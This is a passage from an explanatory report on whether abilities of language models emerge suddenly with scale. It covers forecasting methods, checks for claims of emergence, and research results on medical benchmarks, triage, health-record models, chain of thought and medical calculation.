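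A tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% still looks flat on an ordinary axis, so these graphs alone would not prove that anything changed suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model. They gave the same prompt to the copies from just before and just after the jump. In the earlier copy, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later copy and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. After doing this for every head, they replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential heads together. This closed most of the performance gap, so the earlier copy must already have contained most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

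The researchers then trained small models on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one task, each output depended on three of 16 input values. The loss on each output stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different outputs. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the models learned almost at once. In another task with long inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but started to learn after about 100 steps with it.

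The researchers tested the intervention on the same prompt they had used to select the most influential heads, which makes success more likely. Performance also jumped at different times for different prompts on the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The most influential heads overlapped between prompts by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Nobody has shown that diagnosis or any other complex skill depends on a few attention patterns in this way.

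An ability can change sharply even when the components behind it change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose four models of increasing size take a test that is half easy questions and half hard ones.

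| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40% | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Whole test | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The overall score suggests that nothing happened until the fourth model, although both halves had been changing all along.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this kind of pattern in six tests. They gave MMLU to 56 models and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the models below the jump did on them. They measured performance with a continuous metric, a version of the Brier score that uses only the probability of the correct option. On the hardest questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose, tracing a U-shaped curve. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again, so the first part of the curve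 is an inverted U. The two trends roughly cancelled until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, and overall accuracy began to rise sharply at about that point.

One of the hard questions shows why a larger model might do worse. It asks which way heat does not flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct answer, from cold to hot without external energy, and 29% to the answer that would be right without the "not". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. A model could make the same mistake when asked which medicine a patient should not take. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to a known pattern in other neural networks, where the error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but they do not show that it has the same cause here.

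Sorting the questions by difficulty may have exaggerated the pattern, because "easy" questions were those on which small models did well, and some of that will have been luck. One question in the easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. The small models' average probabilities fell steadily from option A to option D, so they may have preferred the earlier options. Differences between random seeds can also produce dips. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs did not get worse.

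Wu and Lo's metric made the jump on a set of Persian questions gradual, but MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems still rose sharply. They tried to forecast such rises by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the jump, and averaging the two. This anticipated the rise better than one S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. However, they had located the jump using the complete data and chosen curve shapes to suit the patterns they had seen, which a real forecaster could not do.

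### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasters often first predict a large model's loss from smaller models, and then predict its score from that loss.

The first step works better, but it requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was imprecise. They needed 256 for an accurate law, and even then extrapolation magnified small errors.

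The second step often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to predict or showed no trend. Results also depended on the set-up. Scores on a test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. The 39% therefore applies only to this collection of experiments.

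Newer methods try to get more information from models that still fail the task, for example by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss, and that more examples shift this point further. The researchers described the shift as E = k·(log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and in some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute. The formula does not predict how high the score will go.

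Another approach is to show the model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, calculated 80 such measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely ones. They fitted a combination of the measures on some reasoning benchmarks and used it to rank 18 models on others. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. When they forecast scores from early in a training run to a point with 18 times the compute, the error was about half that of existing methods.

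van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test itself easier. They revealed part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and varied the amount of help. Small models that scored almost zero without help then produced scores that rose smoothly. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help and the β values are fitted constants. Because C and H are added together, more help has the same effect as a larger model. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

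Across GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In its worst failure, the standard method used data from only two small models and predicted a score close to 100% for a model that actually got 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. On GSM8K, models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute were enough to predict its score of 25.9% to within 3 points. Averaging several seeds also reduced the average error on that series of models, from 10.2 points with the original runs, mostly one per size, to 3.3 points.

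These are large improvements, but the tests used abilities that were already known to appear and larger models that already existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly notes that researchers have nearly always identified early warning signs inside models after the event. An error of 4 points also matters more near the top of the scale. If a model is forecast to calculate 92% of doses correctly, the true figure could easily be 88% or 96%, and there would be three times as many wrong doses at 88% as at 96%.

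### How to test a claim of emergence

Suppose a developer announces that the ability to calculate doses has emerged in its latest model. Each of the following checks rules out a different explanation for the jump.

1. Score the same answers with a continuous metric, such as the relative error of each dose. If the jump disappears, the cutoff in the strict score produced it. Compare the result with what a guesser would get, since a Brier score can improve a good deal without any knowledge.
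2. Use enough test items to detect rare successes, and report easy and hard items separately. This rules out the possibility that smaller models already had the ability at a rate too low to register, or that opposite trends hid their progress.
3. Test several closely spaced model sizes trained on the same data, and plot the scores against pretraining loss as well as size. Otherwise a gap between sizes can make steady progress look sudden, and a change in the training data can pass for an effect of scale.
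4. Train each size with several seeds and show every result, not just the average. This rules out a lucky large model or an unlucky small one. A few seeds may not be enough, because if 30% of runs succeed, five runs in a row will all fail about 17% of the time.
5. Vary the wording of the prompt, the number of examples and the answer format. If smaller models succeed with a different prompt, they had the ability and only failed to understand what the test wanted.
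6. Look for a change inside the model that coincides with the jump, and intervene on it using prompts that played no part in finding it. If adding the change produces the ability early and removing it takes the ability away, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

A hospital can run only some of these checks itself. It can write more test cases, vary the prompts, and measure how large dosing errors are. For multiple-choice questions, it needs access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. The fourth check is impractical even for most developers, because it requires training their largest model many times to see how often an ability appears. An ability that fails some of these checks may still be real and useful, but its developer has less reason to call it emergent.

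## Do medical scores jump as models grow?

A Google team that included Jason Wei applied the idea of emergence to medicine within months of his and his colleagues' definition. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) suggested that strong performance on medical questions "may be an emergent ability" of language models combined with suitable extra training. In several later studies that compared medical scores across model sizes, most curves rise without a jump.

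### Three sizes of PaLM

The main evidence came from PaLM and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Singhal and colleagues tested both at three sizes on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had four options, and each prompt included five worked examples.

| Parameters | Guessing | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 25% | 25.7% | 35.4% |
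| 62 billion | 25% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| 540 billion | 25% | 58.9% | 60.3% |

The smallest PaLM model scored 25.7%, probably by guessing. On a test of 1,273 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.2 percentage points, and the model's score is well within that distance of chance. The largest model scored far above chance. PaLM therefore meets the first half of Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, that an ability is absent in a smaller model and present in a larger one.

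The second half, unpredictability, is harder to defend, because these scores don't suggest a sudden change between 8 and 540 billion parameters. Each step up in size multiplies the parameter count by about eight or nine, and PaLM gained 15 points in the first step and 18 in the second. With size on a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the scores of the two smaller models predicts 57.0% for the largest, less than two points below its actual score. The same method predicts a score about three points too low for Flan-PaLM. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, PaLM's gains shrank from 17 points to 11, and the prediction is more than six points too high.

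There could still be a jump at smaller model sizes. Every multiple-choice curve starts flat, because a model that guesses at random scores about 25% regardless of its size. Only one PaLM model, the one with 8 billion parameters, is on that flat stretch. A line through the scores of the two smaller models reaches 25% at about 7 billion parameters, so the 8-billion model may be near the start of a steady rise. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether scores rise steadily or turn sharply upward somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

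Other results in the paper are evidence against a fixed size threshold for answering medical questions. Instruction tuning added almost 10 points to the smallest model's MedQA score and 1.4 to the largest's, so the smallest model may have encoded more medical knowledge than it could use in the test's format. The effect was greater on PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract. Tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 34.0%, about chance, to 67.6%, while the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 55.0%.

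The training text also mattered. Singhal and colleagues list earlier MedQA results for much smaller models, including 38.1% for PubMedBERT, which has 100 million parameters. PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% with 2.7 billion parameters, while the general-purpose GPT-Neo scored 33.3% at the same size.

The "extra training" in the claim was instruction prompt tuning, which trains a short string of numbers placed before every prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Singhal and colleagues used it with 40 examples from clinicians to turn Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM. They evaluated Med-PaLM only at 540 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the benefit depends on scale. They also concluded from clinicians' ratings that scale alone is not enough.

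### Medical tasks in the original catalogue

Wei and colleagues' labels for BIG-Bench tasks offer little evidence that medical scores jump as models grow. None of the 67 tasks they called emergent is plainly medical (VitaminC, one of the 67, is about checking facts). Scores improved smoothly on two medical or near-medical tasks, one on human organs and senses and one in Spanish on cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. They left the tasks on suicide risk and Russian medical questions unclassified. Models beat chance on a task about the sites where proteins interact, but their scores did not follow scale.

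The catalogue also includes some of the general skills behind a dose calculation. Unit conversion improved smoothly as models grew, but a task on interpreting units was emergent, with scores staying near chance until PaLM.

MMLU is better evidence for a jump because it includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Wei and colleagues grouped its 57 subjects into four categories, none of which covered only medicine. The Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored around 25% in all four, and the largest models scored much higher, with the biggest gains in the humanities and social sciences. The gap between the model sizes weakens this evidence, but Du and colleagues also found an upward turn in MMLU scores, with many more data points and under continuous metrics. A real upward turn in medical exam scores is therefore plausible, even though the PaLM results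 can't establish one.

### Medmarks: 61 models on 30 benchmarks

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger comparison. It tested 61 models, some in several configurations, on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, a weighted average of how often a model outscores the others. The table gives the averages for the part of the suite that a program can mark without a model judge. "API" models are available to outsiders only through the developer's service.

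| Class | Approximate parameters | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3 to 6 billion | 0.373 |
| Small | 7 to 14 billion | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20 to 32 billion | 0.502 |
| Large | 52 billion or more | 0.546 |
| API | Undisclosed | 0.645 |

Average win rates rise from one size class to the next without a jump, but they are a poor test of emergence. A win rate compares models with each other, not with random guessing, so it doesn't show whether a small model lacks an ability or is just worse at it. Models within a class also differ in company, training data and release date. Jamba2 Mini, with 52 billion parameters, did no better than the average small model, while a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters beat the medium average.

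Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Among the Qwen3 versions that reason before answering, the win rate rose gradually from 0.49 at 4 billion parameters to 0.50 at 8 billion, 0.54 at 14 billion, 0.56 at 30 billion and 0.60 at 235 billion. These rates are averages over many benchmarks, so they could hide a jump on one of them.

Model size seems to affect scores more on some medical benchmarks than on others. On the easy questions in MedConceptsQA, which tests knowledge of the standard codes for diagnoses, tiny models averaged 41% and large ones 95%. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions with about ten options, the averages were about 15% and 29%. Warner and colleagues infer that size matters a great deal for tasks within current models' range but brings "diminishing returns" on very hard ones.

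That inference looks weaker after accounting for guessing, which scores 25% on MedConceptsQA, where each question has four options, and about 10% on MedXpertQA. On MedConceptsQA, tiny models beat guessing by 16 points and large models by 70. On MedXpertQA, the margins were 5 and 19 points, so the margin grew about fourfold on both tests. The small gap between tiny and large models on MedXpertQA may mean only that all the models were near the bottom of the curve of score against model size.

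Neither result fits the definition of emergence, because even the tiny models scored clearly above chance. Any threshold would have to be below 3 billion parameters, or in an older generation of models. The average MedQA score across all configurations in Medmarks was 78%, higher than the best score Flan-PaLM achieved with 540 billion parameters.

### Newer models and rare diseases

The leading models in Medmarks included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, and their developers have since released newer models. The MedXpertQA scores in Medmarks are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

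A more recent hard test uses 2,452 hospital cases of rare disease. The model must write a diagnosis in its own words, so guessing almost never works, and another model judges whether the answer names the right disease. *RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15 GPT-5.6 configurations got 39.9% right. Training for this task raised the score of Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, from 33.4% to 51.6%. It raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 26.1% to 48.8%, above both GPT-5.6 and the larger model's score before this training.

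Dai and colleagues trained their models partly on questions that a frozen copy of the same model wrote from medical sources. The copy kept adjusting the difficulty so that the model being trained would get about half of them right. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose linearly, by 3.9 points for every additional 10²⁰ FLOPs. When they used only the labelled cases, or a fixed set of generated questions, accuracy peaked and then collapsed.

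This curve shows no threshold, but it tracks one model through further training, not the effect of model size. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The comparison with GPT-5.6 favours the trained models, which were trained on cases from the same hospital database, but it is still good evidence that a small model can outperform a larger one on a difficult clinical task.

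### Sending patients to the right department

In many Chinese hospitals, patients go to a specialist department without first seeing a general practitioner, and a nurse at a guidance desk helps them choose which one. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, tested language models on this task in two ways. In the fixed version, the model read a finished conversation and picked one of 35 departments. In the interactive version, it questioned a simulated patient, played by another language model using a real patient's record, and updated its choice after each turn.

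The analysis of scale covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its stated conclusion is that accuracy in the fixed version levelled off at about 32 billion, while accuracy in the interactive version kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. Elsewhere, however, both curves are described as flattening after 32 billion, so the contrast is uncertain.

The plateau in the fixed version does not mean the task needs a model of that size. BERT, an older and far smaller kind of model, reached 76.0% after training on examples of the task, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 78.2% without such training.

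Liu and colleagues also repeated the interactive test with a different model playing the patient. These results come closest to showing a threshold in any of the medical studies. The table shows how often each Qwen2.5 model chose the right department at the start of the conversation and after five turns, using department lists from two hospitals.

| Parameters | Hospital 1, start | Hospital 1, turn 5 | Hospital 2, start | Hospital 2, turn 5 |
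|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.9% | 0.2% | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 47.6% | 21.6% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| 7 billion | 61.3% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| 14 billion | 71.5% | 71.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| 32 billion | 71.8% | 69.8% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 71.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |

At the second hospital, accuracy after five turns tripled between 7 and 14 billion parameters and did not rise further in larger models. Starting accuracy did not jump in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model could already choose a department fairly well from the patient's first description, but its accuracy fell as the conversation went on, while the 14-billion-parameter model's held steady. More than half of the smaller model's fall came in the first turn.

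The answer format may have been part of the problem, because the prompt required the exact name of a department on the list. Guessing among 25 or 45 departments would score 2% to 4%, so the smallest model's final scores of 0.2% and 0.6% suggest that it had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

The threshold does not extend to other model families. At the second hospital, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters held steady at 59%, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B fell from 51% to 22%. Between 7 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 probably gained the ability to stay on task through a conversation. That ability matters a great deal in a clinic, but it is different from knowing which department treats which illness.

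### Models trained on patient records

Other researchers train models on coded health records instead of ordinary text. Each diagnosis, prescription, test result or gap in time becomes one or more tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, a program has the model continue the record many times and counts how often the event occurs. These models can't answer exam questions, but they make it much easier to isolate the effect of model size, because one team can train models of many sizes on the same data.

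In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the electronic health records (EHRs) of about 268,000 patients from a Boston hospital. They fixed the amount of compute and varied the model's size. Models that were too small could not learn enough, and models that were too large used up the compute before seeing enough data, so the loss followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at the best size. As the compute C increased, the best size grew as C^0.58 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.44.

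The researchers then tested how well the models predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who is readmitted than to one who isn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.68 with 1 million parameters, 0.70 with 3 million, 0.72 with 6 million and 0.74 with 9 million. It stayed between 0.74 and 0.75 for models with 28 to 256 million.

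Zhang and colleagues attribute this plateau to a shortage of data. They had 267 million training tokens, but by their scaling laws, models above 28 million parameters need more than 10 billion. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with far more data. Its Comet models were trained on 151 billion tokens from the records of 118 million patients, and performance generally kept improving up to the largest model, which had 1 billion parameters.

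In the Comet experiments, the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.520 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.512, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase both by a factor of about 3.3. The best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for Chinchilla.

Waxler and colleagues also plotted clinical scores against training loss, including scores from copies of the models saved partway through training. The points followed smooth S-shaped curves. Scores rose most steeply at a different loss for each task, so there was no single point at which the models became clinically useful.

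Two studies confirm that the useful model size depends on the task and the amount of data. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) reports that medication predictions stopped improving at 11 million parameters, while disease predictions benefited from models with 32 to 101 million. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) reports that, across more than 80 trained models, the best size increased with the amount of data.

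The AUROC has no cutoff, which helps make these curves smooth, but the number of simulated futures limits what a test can detect. With 20 simulations per patient, the estimated risk moves in steps of five percentage points, and 82% of the time an event with a true risk of 1% doesn't appear in any of the simulations. Comet's scores improved with more simulations, but the gains tapered off at around 64. Its predictions of new diseases were especially sensitive to the number of simulations.

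### Which medical curves show a threshold?

The checks for emergence described earlier lead to different verdicts on these curves.

| Curve | Smallest model compared with guessing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, three sizes of PaLM | At chance | Too few points |
| MMLU, Gopher and Chinchilla | At chance | Too few points |
| Human organs and cryobiology, BIG-Bench | Not needed for the label | Smooth |
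| Qwen3 win rates in Medmarks | Win rates can't show this | Smooth, but an average |
| MedConceptsQA and MedXpertQA, by class | Above chance | No sign of a threshold above 3 billion parameters |
| Referral at the start of the conversation, Qwen2.5 | Above chance | Gradual, then flat |
| Referral after five turns, Qwen2.5 | Below chance | Threshold between 7 and 14 billion parameters at hospital 2, less sharp at hospital 1 |
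| Readmission, Boston records | Above chance | Smooth, then flat |
| Clinical scores against loss, Comet | Varies by task | Smooth |

The referral threshold is the only clear one, but it has yet to pass the remaining checks. Scoring was all or nothing, so the 7-billion-parameter model might have ranked the right department a close second and still scored zero. Recording the probability of each department after every turn would show whether it did. Accepting near-matches to a department's name would show how much of the jump came from the answer format. The comparison also included only one Qwen2.5 model of each size, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds show that a single series can be misleading.

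The most useful experiment for medical exams would be to repeat Du and colleagues' comparison of models by pretraining loss, using MedQA questions. If all the models' scores began to rise at the same loss, that would support Singhal and colleagues' suggestion much better than results from three sizes of PaLM can.

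## Which abilities that came with scale help with clinical tasks?

An ability can be useful in a clinic whether it appeared suddenly or gradually. As language models grew, they recalled more facts, learned more from examples in the prompt, calculated more accurately, and began to benefit from instruction tuning and chain of thought. All of these have obvious medical uses, but the evidence that they help is much better for some than for others.

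### Recalling medical knowledge

Recalling facts helps with clinical tasks such as checking whether two medicines interact, and most current models do it well. The models that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged about 83% on PubHealthBench and CareQA, two tests of general health knowledge. They were less accurate on exact details, with averages from 53% to 78% across the three difficulty levels of MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes.

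In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how large a model has to be for recall and for harder tasks. They tested 32 general and eight medical models at three levels. The first level uses ordinary exam questions. The second puts the same questions in harder forms, such as asking whether a statement is true or whether the right answer is among the options. The third uses 2,176 real hospital admissions, and the model has to order tests and then name the disease. The table gives scores for two model families, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result.

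| Level | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | 37.3 | 63.7 | 42.9 | 67.8 |
| The same questions in harder forms | 11.5 | 41.8 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Ordering tests and diagnosing | 10.5 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 16.1 |

Zhou and colleagues advise that models of about 10 billion parameters are generally sufficient for knowledge questions, while diagnosis and treatment recommendations need larger ones. Their scores only partly support this. On the exam questions, the large models scored about 25 points higher than the small ones, so whether a small model is sufficient depends on how many errors the user can accept. On diagnosis, the large models scored about 1.7 times as high as the small ones, roughly the same ratio as on the exam questions. None of the third-level tasks involved choosing a treatment, so the advice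 about treatment goes beyond the evidence.

Any such size limit also goes out of date quickly. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 56.2 on the exam questions, more than twice the score of the 65-billion-parameter version of the original Llama (26.6).

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A hospital might show a model a few notes with the diagnoses marked, then ask it to mark the diagnoses in the next note. This would be much cheaper than further training, but there is little medical evidence that it helps, because few experiments compare the same model with and without examples. Singhal and colleagues worked with clinicians to write the examples for their exam prompts, typically three to five each, but they used examples in all their main comparisons, so we don't know how much the examples helped.

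Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, tested how well examples in a prompt can replace training. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo two examples per prompt and asked it to extract diseases, symptoms, medicines and clinical events, and to match doctors' wording to standard disease terms. It did worse on all these tasks than models that other researchers had trained for the purpose, including much smaller ones. The model dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

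### Following instructions

A patient who asks a health question needs an answer that is complete, safe and understandable as well as correct. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 140 questions that members of the public might ask. Clinicians wrote answers, and so did Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, two models with 540 billion parameters each. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and five people without medical training judged whether the answers were helpful.

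| Share of answers that | Clinicians | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with the scientific consensus | 92.9% | 61.9% | 92.9% |
| show correct recall of medical knowledge | 97.8% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| leave out important information | 11.1% | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| contain wrong or inappropriate content | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| could lead to harm | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |
| are helpful, according to lay raters | 91.1% | 60.6% | 80.3% |

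Flan-PaLM was one of the largest models of its time and had already had general instruction tuning, yet clinicians thought almost a third of its answers could lead to harm. Singhal and colleagues therefore concluded that "scale alone is insufficient". Med-PaLM differed from Flan-PaLM only in additional tuning on 40 examples from clinicians. This tuning brought most ratings close to those of the clinicians' own answers.

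The exception was wrong or inappropriate content, which became slightly more common. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning led the model to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. Lay raters thought that Flan-PaLM had addressed the user's question 90.8% of the time, so its main weakness was the content of its answers rather than interpreting requests.

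The large differences between the two models are convincing, but the near-ties with clinicians are less so. Only one clinician rated each answer, and judgements of possible harm vary a good deal between people. With 140 questions, 5.7% and 5.9% are both about eight answers.

Even newer models do not always follow simple instructions about format. Warner and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. A doctor can pick the answer out of a paragraph, but a program that copies answers into patients' records may not be able to.

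### Reasoning in steps

When a model writes out its chain of thought, a doctor can check the steps behind a diagnosis. Singhal and colleagues were surprised to find that chain of thought, which helps models with maths problems, did not improve scores on medical exams. In the largest Flan-PaLM, it left the MedQA score at 60.3% and lowered the MedMCQA score from 56.5% to 53.6%. Sampling 11 chains and taking the most common answer raised these scores to 67.6% and 57.6%, but lowered the score on PubMedQA.

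Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, ran a much larger test on text from health records, case reports and online consultations. They gave 95 models 87 tasks in nine languages, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning first. Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points. Four models showed the same decline when the researchers reworded the prompts.

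On average, weaker models lost more, but there were many exceptions. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had the largest gain, while one with 32 billion lost 6.5 points.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in four ways:

- **Length.** They sorted each model's answers by the length of the reasoning and compared them with the same model's direct answers to the same cases. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% with the shortest reasoning to 15% with the longest.
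- **Medical concepts.** A program listed the medical concepts in each text and in the model's reasoning about it. The more the two lists overlapped, the smaller the loss.
- **Vocabulary.** Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Reasoning that led to correct answers contained more names of diseases and treatments.
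- **Types of error.** OpenAI's o3 acted as a model judge for four models on three tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting deaths. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of the other models'. Me-LLaMA, a medical model, also omitted important facts from the record in 88% of cases.

A clinician checked a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors the judge had reported, but this doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. The clinician also saw cases in which a model had mistaken a patient's past condition for a current one.

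The finding about length does not prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, because long reasoning may mostly be a sign of a hard case. Warner and colleagues also saw models write more on questions they got wrong, but raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved scores on almost every benchmark. Some of the loss may also come from format, because many of the tasks require output in an exact structure, and a model may be more likely to break that structure after writing several paragraphs.

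Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason before they answer, instead of relying on the prompt to make them do so. This reverses the result on some tasks but not on others. The table compares models with and without such reasoning, and its scales differ from row to row.

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 87 clinical text tasks, Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 40.0 |
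| Exam questions, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Exam questions in harder forms, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 42.4 | 65.5 |
| Ordering tests and diagnosing, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 19.4 | 26.5 |
| Ordering tests and diagnosing, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Health record analysis, Qwen3 8B | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Health record analysis, EHR-R1 8B | 55.5 | 58.9 |

The first row, from Wu and colleagues' own data, is the most direct check. Qwen3's thinking mode raised the score by 6 points at 8 billion parameters and by about 2 points at 32 and 235 billion. But the 8-billion version lost 2.9 of those 6 points when the prompt also included an instruction to write out the steps. DeepSeek-R1, another model trained to reason, lost 2.1 points with the same instruction.

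Whether reasoning helps also depends on how the model was trained. *EHR-R1* (2025) reports that general reasoning slightly lowered the scores of ordinary Qwen3 models on health records, but helped models trained on examples of reasoning about such records.

Reasoning seems to help least with writing. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) tested models on SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's composite score by 0.03 to 0.09 on all three collections of consultations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell slightly on two collections and rose slightly on the third. A summary has to stay close to what people said, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning does the most harm when it moves away from the source text.

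### Calculating with tools

Doctors often need a number that depends on several facts about a patient, such as creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function that helps them choose a safe dose. For a man, the Cockcroft-Gault formula multiplies 140 minus his age by his weight in kilograms, then divides the result by 72 times his blood creatinine level in mg/dL. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 2 mg/dL, this gives (70 × 72)/(72 × 2) = 35 millilitres per minute.

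MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations with 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. For each question, the model must extract the right values from a patient note, recall the formula and do the arithmetic. Answers from a formula may be off by up to 5%, while point-based scores must match exactly. If a model uses a creatinine level of 1 from an earlier admission, it gets a creatinine clearance of 70 instead of 35, even with a perfect calculator.

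*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) collects earlier results and tests what happens when the prompt includes the formula. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a program do the calculation.

| Model | Without help | With help | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
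| GPT-4 | 50.9% | 48.5% | Running code |
| GLM-4.6V | 51.9% | 81.5% | Formula in the prompt |
| GLM-4.7, 275 questions | 36.0% | 85.5% | Formula in the prompt |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 69.5% | 86.7% | Ready-made calculator programs |

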